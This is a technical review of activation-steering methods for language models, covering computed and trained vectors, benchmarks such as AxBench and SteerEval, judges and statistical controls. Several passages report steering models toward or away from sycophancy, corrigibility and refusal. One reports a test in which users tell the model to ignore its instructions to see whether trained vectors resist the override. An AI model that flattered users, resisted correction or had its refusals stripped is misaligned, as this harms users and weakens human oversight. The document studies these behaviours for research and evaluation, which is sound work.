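Setting the derivative to zero gives $u$ as the average of $h_k^{+} - h_k^{-}$, so finding it doesn't require gradient descent. The first principal component also solves an optimisation problem, since it maximises a variance.

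The quantity that each method optimises matters more. The formula above contains only hidden states, whereas the losses for latent steering vectors and REMEDI measure the model's output. REMEDI's loss also penalises unwanted changes. With a computed vector, the researcher discovers side effects afterwards and can only change the data, the strength of the edit or where it is applied.

When an edit is optimised directly for the output, success on the training targets is little evidence that it uses a concept the model already has, since vectors could also be trained to reproduce random words. A computed vector that works is better evidence, because its direction was not adjusted to produce the result. This difference matters much more for studying the model than for only controlling it.

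### Few examples

Wehner and colleagues compared published results for representation engineering and fine-tuning, and found that representation engineering controlled the model better in 72% of comparisons, including every comparison with fewer than 500 examples. They counted BiPO and other trained edits as representation engineering, so the result doesn't show that steering with computed vectors in particular needs less data than training. They also caution that most of the comparisons come from papers about representation engineering, which biases the figures in its favour.

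How much data an edit needs probably depends more on how simple it is than on whether it is learned or computed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that many complicated functions can fit a small set of examples and then fail on new ones. Wehner and colleagues cite an experiment on a simplified classification task in which more flexible edits could control harder tasks but needed more data, while simple ones worked with little. REMEDI's function has 16.8 million trained numbers, so it can overfit far more easily than a single vector. But a single trained vector has as many numbers as a computed one, so comparing REMEDI with a difference in means mixes the effect of flexibility with the effect of training.

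### The cost of choosing settings

Computing a vector takes only minutes. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a method that changes selected entries of the hidden states. The paper reports about 15 minutes of preparation, using no more GPU memory than running the model. Backpropagation takes time and extra memory.

Most of the work in steering comes after the vectors are computed, when researchers search for a layer and strength that work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the right strength often varies between concepts and even between prompts, so researchers commonly try many coefficients and generate complete responses with each. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 combinations for every behaviour. Computing the vectors for all the layers took 600 forward passes, two for each training question. Testing every combination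 on 50 validation questions took 5,500 steered answers. In their open-ended experiments, a full search meant generating and judging 3,520 complete responses per behaviour.

They then looked for a cheaper way to choose the layer, using a measure from Braun's earlier work. It shows how clearly the positive and negative training examples separate along the steering vector. If one scales positions along the vector so that the two averages fall at 1 and −1, the measure is

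$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

where $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups. If both are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The calculation uses hidden states that the program has already recorded, so it requires no more runs of the model.

Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ reduced the search from 110 combinations of layer and strength to 5. On multiple-choice questions, this achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$, with 15 combinations, achieved 97%, and a median of 90–100% in open-ended text. The shortcut was less reliable for hallucination, where the three layers gave 76% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 96% after the full search. The strength must still be chosen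 by testing, so the labelled validation questions remain necessary.

A larger example is *IDEEA* (2026), which adapts its edit to each input. Collecting the hidden states takes one forward pass over the data, but reproducing all the reported searches takes about 1,200 GPU-hours. *IDEEA* argues that steering itself doesn't require this much compute, because most of it is used to generate text for evaluation, and fine-tuning would need the same evaluation plus a new training run for each setting. This is true if both methods have the same number of settings to test. But training also sets an edit's strength, so REMEDI didn't need to search over coefficients and only needed its 28 trained editors to choose a layer. A fair comparison would include all the compute used to reach a working edit, including the compute used on rejected settings.

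### Trying a prompt first

Each method's effect on memory use and speed also needs measuring. In *On representation steering*, a note published at Stanford, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) objects to papers that just describe steering as very efficient. They usually argue that a steering prompt takes up memory and slows the model down, while a vector has almost no effect on either. Wu, first author on *AXBENCH*, agrees that a vector is more efficient, but calculates that the saving is small in long conversations.

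While a model generates text, it stores values in memory for every earlier token. A 100-token prompt accounts for about 2.4% of these values when the whole context has 4,096 tokens, and 0.6% when it has 16,384. Wu estimates that a steering vector adds about 0.02% to the memory at the shorter length. The note's estimates of the extra computation a prompt requires are inconsistent. For a 400-token prompt in a 4,096-token context, its table gives 0.24%, while its conclusion gives less than 0.06% for contexts longer than about that length. Either amount is too small to justify choosing a vector over a prompt. In a short exchange, the prompt takes up a much larger share of the context, so a vector's memory advantage could matter more.

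Wu recommends starting with a prompt and using it as the baseline for any steering method. This is sensible for both jobs because a prompt requires no training examples, layer search or access to hidden states, and a user can check within minutes whether the model now calls Anita an attorney or disagrees when it should.

Prompts work less well when the user pressures the model to do something it should avoid, because later text can override an instruction. Wu describes trained edits that kept suppressing a concept under attacks that defeated prompts. Reducing sycophancy is a similar problem, because the user's messages push the model towards agreement. But those results are for trained edits, so they don't show that a computed vector would resist the pressure as well.

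## Measuring whether an edit worked

The results published in 2023 don't show whether REMEDI or a steering vector was the better way to change a model, because the papers used different tasks, models and scores. Hernandez and colleagues scored occupations and facts about entities. Turner and colleagues mostly scored wedding-related words, and added toxicity and sentiment in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers about the model's own behaviour. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both used TruthfulQA, but their results are still hard to compare because Li's team mainly scored written answers, while Zou's scored which option the model found most probable.

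The scores for REMEDI and Contrastive Activation Addition also measure different things. REMEDI's efficacy of 98.2% is the share of cases in which the new completion is more probable than the old one, while Contrastive Activation Addition's corrigibility score of .83 is an average probability. If only two answers were possible and an edit raised the probability of the wanted one from .49 to .51 in every case, efficacy would rise from 0 to 100%, but the average probability would rise by .02.

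| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New fact more probable than the old one | The edit changed a particular prediction | The size of the change, and its effect on longer text |
| Number of topic words | The text moved towards a topic | Whether the text makes sense |
| Perplexity on existing text | The model now expects such text more | What the model would write itself |
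| Toxicity or sentiment classifier | The tone of free text changed | Relevance, and often fluency |
| Probability of a multiple-choice answer | Small shifts, without any judge | Whether free replies change too |

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) object that counting words works only for topics, since no list of words identifies a corrigible reply. They want tests that resemble the intended use, take account of the model's probabilities as well as the text it generates, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unedited model as a baseline.

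### Multiple choice and free text

Pres and colleagues illustrate the first of these demands with the corrigibility vector. They told Llama 2 Chat that it was not controllable, then asked whether it would authorise a change that made its tone more formal. With the vector added, the model authorised the change when it had two options to choose from, but without them the edit failed and the model replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

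That is a single example, but Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. He applied Contrastive Activation Addition to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice gains held up very well on new questions, averaging .125 on the questions used to choose the settings and .124 on the test questions. He then gave the models 24 free-text prompts for each of three behaviours, and another model rated the replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour:

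| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, which looks more like general disruption than control.

A single free-text reply can also be misleading. In another example from Pres and colleagues, the model had to complete a sentence about whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. With the myopia vector added, it chose "the latter", which made the edit look like a failure even though more than half the probability was on impatient answers. "Immediate" had a probability of .39, the same as "latter", and "shorter" and "short" had another .16 between them. None of these three impatient answers was among the unedited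 model's ten most probable words. Sampling several replies would have revealed the shift.

Their own method uses 50 open-ended prompts, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, written by GPT-4. It measures how the edit changes the probability of each continuation. Inference-Time Intervention made truthful continuations more probable and false ones less probable by about the same amount. The myopia vector made both kinds less probable, but lowered the far-sighted ones more. This would have looked like a success if only the gap between them were measured, even though the short-sighted continuations had become less likely. The method's main weakness is that Llama 2 might never write sentences like GPT-4's, so the method can't fully replace evaluating free text.

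### Four kinds of test

The right test also depends on what a researcher wants to claim about a direction. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- **Correlation:** Readings along the direction predict the concept in new texts. This is evidence that the hidden states contain the information.
- **Manipulation:** Adding or subtracting the direction changes the output compared with a baseline. This is evidence of a causal effect.
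- **Termination:** Removing the direction makes the model worse at a task that needs the concept. This is evidence that the direction is necessary.
- **Recovery:** Researchers remove the concept completely, then put back only this direction. If the ability returns, the direction is sufficient.

Their comparison of directions for pleasantness, which they call utility, covers the first three. The trained classifier (logistic regression) did best on correlation but had almost no effect in the manipulation test, while "Love" minus "Hate" fell short only on termination. The difference in means and the first principal component did well on all three. So did K-means, which sorts unlabelled examples into two groups and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The comparison didn't include a recovery test, so it can't show that any of these directions is sufficient.

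The manipulation test was also lenient. It recorded only which of the two completions was more positive, so a tiny difference counted as much as a large one, and a vector that worked in only one direction could pass.

By these standards, REMEDI has strong evidence from manipulation, because its edits usually worked, but weak evidence from correlation, because its probe predicted errors poorly. Hernandez and colleagues ran no termination or recovery tests. Their absence matters little to someone who only wants to change the output, which manipulation tests directly, but it matters more for the claim that an edit has found the model's own representation of a fact.

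### How AxBench scores a reply

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, needed one scoring rule for 500 different concepts. For each concept, the steered model answers ordinary instructions that usually have nothing to do with it. GPT-4o mini then rates every reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

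$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For ratings of 2, 1 and 2, the denominator is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 1.5. An ordinary average treats some replies very differently:

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
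| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe. A fluent essay about the bridge gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency. A slightly awkward recipe that mentions the bridge gets 1 for each. An ordinary average would rank the essay higher, at 1.33 against 1. A normal recipe from the unedited model gets 0, 2 and 2, so an edit that did nothing would also average 1.33.

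The benchmark still takes an ordinary average over replies, so a mean score of 1 could come from a method that always works moderately well or from one that works perfectly half the time and fails completely the other half.

The instruction rating is also easy to satisfy. The judge must consider only whether the reply is on topic and ignore whether it is coherent or informative. A recipe that would make someone ill could get full marks, so the rating can't replace a test of the model's knowledge and reasoning.

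### Model judges

The wording of a judge's instructions can change the result. Wu and colleagues first asked the judge for one overall rating, but it usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They needed the fluency rating because a steered model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the concept and the instruction. Asking the judge to explain itself before rating also worked much better than asking for the rating alone.

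A judge's reliability depends on what it has to recognise. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human on 248 of 250 replies when deciding whether the model had wrongly refused a request. Refusals are usually obvious from the text. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) gave their judge a harder task in *SteerCheck*, assessing replies in an experiment on whether steering made models correct factual errors. Measured against human ratings, the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores over the categories) was only .562, so they relied on the human ratings, which supported the effect in one of the two models. Raj didn't check his judge against people, so the free-text scores above are less certain than the multiple-choice results.

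A judge may record a fall in sycophancy when an edit has broken the model's output, because a model that repeats one word forever doesn't flatter the user. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) therefore counts unusable replies separately. It treats a setting as healthy only if at most 20% of the replies are empty, nearly empty or stuck in a loop. Mistral 7B met this standard at coefficients from −2.5 to 2.5. At −6, and at 6 or above, at least 80% of its replies were unusable.

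Leaving out broken replies can make an edit look better than it is. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each didn't finish, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven of them involved subtracting the refusal vector. He reports these exclusions separately, which is necessary because the average ratings omit them.

Adding a test that doesn't need a judge reduces the dependence on one. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a judge for free text, but also checks its steering method on two-option TruthfulQA questions, where the more probable letter counts as the answer. The test averages over three random orderings of the options, which makes it harder to mistake a bias toward the letter A for truthfulness.

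### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

A search over coefficients will find some that appear to work well by luck. Suppose that 14 coefficients each have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 10 prompts. If the outcomes are independent, the best of the 14 will appear to succeed about 76% of the time on average, but it will average 50% on new prompts.

AxBench tries 14 strengths and has 10 instructions for each concept. It uses five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chooses one strength for each method using all its English test prompts, and acknowledges that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. Its main comparison depends less on that choice because it plots each method's results over a range of strengths.

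The coefficient with the strongest effect on the behaviour may also weaken the model's other abilities too much, so Raj sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the loss of accuracy before choosing one. He measures the change in accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each. A coefficient is acceptable only if the lower end of every interval is above $-\varepsilon$. He picks the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour and, without changing it further, tests it on new questions of both kinds.

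| Permitted loss | Settings with a nonzero coefficient | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the capability test. An edit can fail that test without doing serious damage. If it changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, random variation alone puts the lower end of the interval at about −1 point. Raj acknowledges that the 1-point limit may therefore reject harmless edits.

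A model can also pass these tests and still lose other abilities. With the coefficients chosen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings, but the average is still worrying. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. In the same paper, a judge also compares steered replies with the same model's unsteered replies, so a win rate below 50% means the edit made the replies worse.

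### Random and shuffled vectors

Any large enough change to the hidden states affects the output. Adding a random vector helps show how much of an edit's effect comes from the size of the change alone, but a single random vector is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random vector lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. The intended vector had a much larger effect, but a different random vector might have changed the rate by more than the first one did, or in the other direction.

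Two vectors of the same length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector so that all of them changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. After this adjustment, a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had a larger effect than any of the 320 random vectors. This test is fairly easy to pass, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to the sycophancy vector.

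A harder control uses the same contrast pairs but decides at random which text in each pair counts as positive. Four of 320 such shuffled vectors beat the real one, enough for it to fail the researchers' strict statistical test. All four had a cosine similarity above .80 with the real vector, so they were nearly the same edit. Shuffling makes the part that all pairs share mostly cancel, but the unrelated parts cancel too, and rescaling the vector to a useful strength enlarges whatever remains of both. The standard deviation of the similarity between shuffled vectors and the real one is roughly

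$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (d_k^\top u)^2}{\sum_k \|d_k\|^2}}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference for pair $k$ and $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1. For this vector, $A$ was .61 and the measured value was .58. Adding more pairs does not automatically reduce it.

Raj used 20 random and 20 shuffled vectors for each setting, as well as random vectors matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. The real vectors had an average effect of .124, while the average for each control was close to zero. The average for the shuffled vectors could be misleading, because vectors that happen to point towards the behaviour cancel out vectors that point away from it. Researchers should also report how widely the shuffled results vary and how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one.

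### A procedure for testing an edit

The following steps work for either family of methods, whether the goal is to make a model identify Anita as an attorney or to make it less sycophantic.

1. **Separate the prompts.** Collect prompts that resemble the intended use, and divide them into one set for making the edit, one for choosing its settings and one for the final test. With 50 test replies, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 300, it is about 6.
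2. **Write a good prompt as a baseline.** Improve it using the same prompts that will determine the edit's settings. AxBench has a language model write this baseline from a description of the concept. Score the unedited model as well.
3. **Try several coefficients.** Include zero and, if the edit should work both ways, negative values. Raj used nine, from −2 to 2. Generate complete replies and reject any coefficient that often produces broken text. For a trained edit such as REMEDI, compare layers and loss weights instead.
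4. **Test other abilities.** Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, then choose the setting with the largest effect within that limit. Include open-ended problems as well as multiple-choice questions. For a factual edit, also ask about other people mentioned in the same text.
5. **Run the controls.** Use at least 20 random vectors, matched to the edit by their effect on unrelated prompts, and add shuffled ones if the edit came from contrast pairs. For REMEDI, one could train a second editor on descriptions paired with the wrong targets.
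6. **Fix every setting and run the final test.** Compare the edit, the prompt and the unedited model on the unused prompts and on new capability questions. Don't tell the judge which method produced a reply, and have people rate a sample. Report the concept, relevance and fluency ratings separately, along with the share of broken replies.
7. **Keep the result if the edit fails.** Anyone who then tries another coefficient on the same test prompts is using them to choose settings, and needs new ones for the next final test.

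## Later trained edits and tests on the same data

From 2024 on, researchers developed new trained edits. They also began to train old and new methods on the same examples and score them the same way, so they can directly measure how much training helps.

### Rewriting part of a hidden state

REMEDI adds a vector that depends on a description but not on the hidden state it modifies. LoReFT (Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT), the main method in *ReFT* (2024), computes its edit from the hidden state itself:

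$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has $r$ rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Each row is a direction in the space of hidden states, so $Rh$ gives the position of $h$ along those $r$ directions. The edit replaces this position with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Gradient descent trains $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the target text more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen.

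Suppose $R$ = (1, 0), $W$ = (0, 2) and $b$ = 3. For the hidden state (3, 1), the old position is 3 and the new position is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, so the result is (5, 1). For (3, −1), the old position is also 3, but the new position is 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1, so the result is (1, −1). The same trained edit raises the first entry in one case and lowers it in the other, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

A fixed steering vector is a special case of LoReFT. If $W = R$, the two terms containing $h$ cancel, and the edit adds the constant $R^{\top}b$. If $W = 0$, the edit sets the position to $b$ whatever it was before. LoReFT can learn either of these edits or something in between.

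With $r = 4$ and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the edit has 32,772 trained parameters at each layer, about 1/500 as many as REMEDI's function. It changes only a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds doesn't grow with the length of the text.

*ReFT* presents the method as a replacement for LoRA, the standard way to train small low-rank additions to a model's weights. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, LoReFT beat LoRA and the other adapters, and it trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. But the training set had about 170,000 examples, far more than are usually available for steering towards a concept.

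### One direction for reading and writing

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench in January 2025, reduces the edit to a single direction, $w$. The method uses $w$ both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. In training, it first takes a reading at every token:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i^{\top} w)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The program averages the $k$ largest readings in the text and adds $w$, multiplied by that average, to every hidden state:

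$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

If the readings at four tokens are 0, 5, 1 and 3, and $k$ is 2, every token receives $4w$. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|$$

The first term raises the probability of a response that contains the concept. The second penalises the readings outside the top $k$, here 0 and 1, so that $w$ responds strongly at a few tokens and hardly at all elsewhere. After training, the user ignores the readings and adds $w$ at a chosen strength, as with a difference in means.

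### The AxBench results

AxBench tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contain the concept, and the other 72 are ordinary. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, and the detection score is AUROC.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
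| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT (representation engineering) | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Plainly trained vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting steers best, trained edits mostly come next, and computed vectors are far behind. The order is very different for detection, where the difference in means leads, though its advantage over the probe and ReFT-r1 isn't statistically significant. The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but barely steers, which is the clearest case so far of a direction that is good for reading a concept from the hidden states but bad for writing it into them. ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can do both fairly well if it is trained for both.

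Prompting clearly outperforms LoReFT only in the larger model. In the 2B model, LoReFT and prompting are practically tied, at 0.701 and 0.698 for one set of concepts and 0.722 and 0.731 for the other. In the 9B model, prompting scores about 1.07 on both sets, while LoReFT stays below 0.78. The larger model follows the prompt better, and LoReFT benefits much less from the extra capability.

The plainly trained vector in the last row of the table has a puzzlingly low score of 0.026, a ninth of the score for the difference in means. It is a single vector trained by gradient descent to make the 72 concept-containing responses more probable, much as Subramani and colleagues trained a vector for one sentence. One could conclude that training alone is useless and that ReFT-r1's performance depends entirely on its additional components.

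I doubt that this conclusion survives the later experiments.

AxBench trained that vector at one fixed strength and then tested it at many. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the same loss but multiplied the vector by a randomly chosen strength at each training step. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares the results. The score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 in the 2B model and from 0.024 to 0.788 in the 9B model, while the difference in means scored 0.297 and 0.322 on the same concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues also searched harder for good training settings, so the random strengths may not explain the whole rise. Still, on this benchmark, a trained vector can score more than twice as high as a computed one of the same size, added in the same way.

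### Was the test fair to computed vectors?

The score of 0.127 for LAT is weak evidence about representation engineering as Zou and colleagues practised it. Wu and colleagues left out the template that asks about the concept. They also pooled the hidden states of all tokens from all the training texts, rather than recording only the last token, and paired them at random. A pair might consist of a comma from one response and a noun from another. If the two sets of texts have similar numbers of tokens, about half the pairs come from texts with the same label, so the difference within those pairs can't reflect the presence of the concept.

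The missing template matters more than the random pairing, since Zou and colleagues also paired texts at random when they had no labels. Without the template, nothing makes the concept the main way in which the hidden states vary. The AxBench paper reports that LAT did about equally well when it used only the positive examples, so the direction probably had little to do with the contrast between texts with and without the concept. The benchmark also didn't test contrast vectors or LoRRA, Zou and colleagues' strongest controllers.

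The difference in means was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, in answer to different instructions. The subtraction therefore includes any average difference between the two models' writing styles. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by using pairs that differ in a single letter. Trained edits can also pick up GPT-4o mini's style, but the words that express the concept are often those to which the unedited model assigns the lowest probability, so they probably have a large influence on the loss.

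Sparse autoencoders have been defended most explicitly. These networks rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large learned set, with each vector intended to stand for one recognisable feature. AxBench took its concepts from automatically written descriptions of such features, so a wrong description makes a working feature look useless. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". On several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting.

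The rebuttal is only partly convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the 50 best matches from each forum, and their simple tags also raised the score for prompting, so some of the improvement comes from easier concepts. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* cites stronger evidence from AxBench's own concepts, where better feature selection raised the 9B score from 0.191 to 0.546. Poor labels and poor selection explain much of the original failure, but even the improved score is well below that of a good trained vector.

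### Training on preferences

The next improvement came from the loss. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), the method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, an ordinary one, $y$, and one that contains the concept, $y^c$. With the vector added, the second should become more probable than the first:

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x, \text{edit}) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x, \text{edit})$$

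Dividing by the lengths, $|y^c|$ and $|y|$, stops the loss from favouring short responses. The weight $\beta$ is the amount by which the unedited model prefers the ordinary response:

$$\beta = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\, 1\big)$$

If the two log-probabilities are −50 and −80, $\beta$ is 30. The less likely the wanted response is under the model, the more weight it gets.

A second term trains the opposite behaviour. It removes the direction $w$ from the hidden state wherever the reading is positive,

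$$h' = h - \frac{\text{ReLU}(h^{\top}w)}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and rewards the model for then preferring the ordinary response. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\Delta^{-}$ is the corresponding quantity for the second term.

BiPO, the earlier preference method, measures probabilities relative to those of the unedited model, which tends to keep the edited model close to its normal behaviour. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the aim is something the model would hardly ever do, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They trained both methods on 72 pairs per concept:

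| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Vector, plain loss | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

(The Gemma 2 columns are for layers 10 and 20. The Gemma 3 columns use 100 concepts and revised data, so scores are comparable only within a column.)

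All three RePS edits beat prompting in the smallest model, and none does in the others. BiPO's vectors score lower than the difference in means, so training with a badly chosen loss can work worse than simple subtraction. RePS clearly improves on the plain loss in the Gemma 2 models, but raises scores by only 0.01 to 0.04 in the Gemma 3 models. The more flexible edits lose their advantage as the models grow, and LoReFT's scores fall sharply. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for training settings might help LoRA and LoReFT, so the ranking of the three edits is less certain than prompting's lead in the larger models.

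In the Gemini experiments at Google DeepMind, the steering vectors worked at first in both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and mostly preserved other abilities. They lost their advantage only when prompting improved. The RePS paper cites these experiments as evidence that BiPO is less effective in production-sized models. Turner and Kurzeja still consider their method, BiDPO, effective and say it needs little data. They add that TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness. Their result fits the AxBench pattern, in which edits have to meet a higher standard in stronger models.

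Trained vectors compare better with prompts when a user tries to override them. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rules like those in system prompts, then subtracted them to suppress the behaviour while the user told the model to ignore its instructions. In the 27B model, RePS scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. In the 12B model, the scores were 0.870, 0.427 and 0.171. Prompting was better at suppressing ordinary concepts in every model when there was no attack. Against another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, the vector did much better than a prompt placed first and about as well as one placed last. None of these tests included a difference-in-means vector, so they can't show whether the resistance comes from training or just from editing hidden states.

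### Broad aims and exact words

AxBench's concepts are often narrow, such as "terms related to apple trees", while the computed vectors of 2023 were mostly meant to steer broad behaviour. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SteerEval, with three levels of detail to test whether this difference matters. For example, the model might be steered to express autonomy at the first level, to do so by describing its decisions as its own at the second, and to use the word "self-authored" at the third. The benchmark covers three areas (personality, sentiment and language features), with eight concepts per level in each area. Each concept has 70 training pairs, and the two answers in a pair differ in as few words as possible.

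The next table shows the scores from the paper's main results, averaged over the three areas and the three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The averages in the paper's text differ slightly. Scores range from 0 to 4 and combine the same three ratings as AxBench.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
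| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Principal component | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad aims, at the first two levels, the difference in means works nearly as well as RePS or a plain prompt, so training adds almost nothing. At the third level, the difference in means fails almost completely, RePS works some of the time, and prompting works as well as it does at the first two.

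This explains much of the AxBench ranking. Closely matched pairs probably helped the difference in means on SteerEval, but the pairs at the third level are just as closely matched, so close matching alone isn't enough. This is likely because using a particular word requires a strong push at one point in the text, which a constant push at every token can't provide without disturbing the rest of the text. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, though. SteerEval's questions are about the relevant area, so even the unsteered model scores about 1 at the first two levels.

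Computed vectors can beat a prompt on broad behaviour. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors, each for one kind of social bias, such as age or race. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, the bias test that supplied their training data, and did better than prompting. The improvement was 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third, so much of the benefit may be specific to BBQ.

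### Editing only the prompt

The vectors described so far need a separate search for a good strength, and most apply to every token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, from May 2026, avoids that search and edits only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, a little like Activation Addition, which edited the first few. Attention then carries the effect into the response.

Gradient descent trains the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$ in $h' = h + \alpha v$. Training is unstable if both start at arbitrary sizes, so the paper works out how they should scale with $n$, the number of entries in a hidden state. The entries of $v$ start at a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, $\alpha$ starts at a size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and their learning rates scale the same way. This keeps $\alpha v$ from exploding or vanishing as $n$ grows. Researchers must tune the remaining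 constants once per layer of a model, but not for each new concept.

With a preference loss, these prompt-only, four-token vectors scored 0.803 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.905 in Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 in Qwen2.5-32B. RePS vectors applied to every token scored 0.756, 0.892 and 0.947, and prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. The four-token vectors therefore beat prompting in the 2B model and lost clearly to it in the 9B model, then beat it narrowly in the 32B model, on 100 concepts. How they compare with prompting depends on how well a particular model responds to steering prompts as well as on its size.

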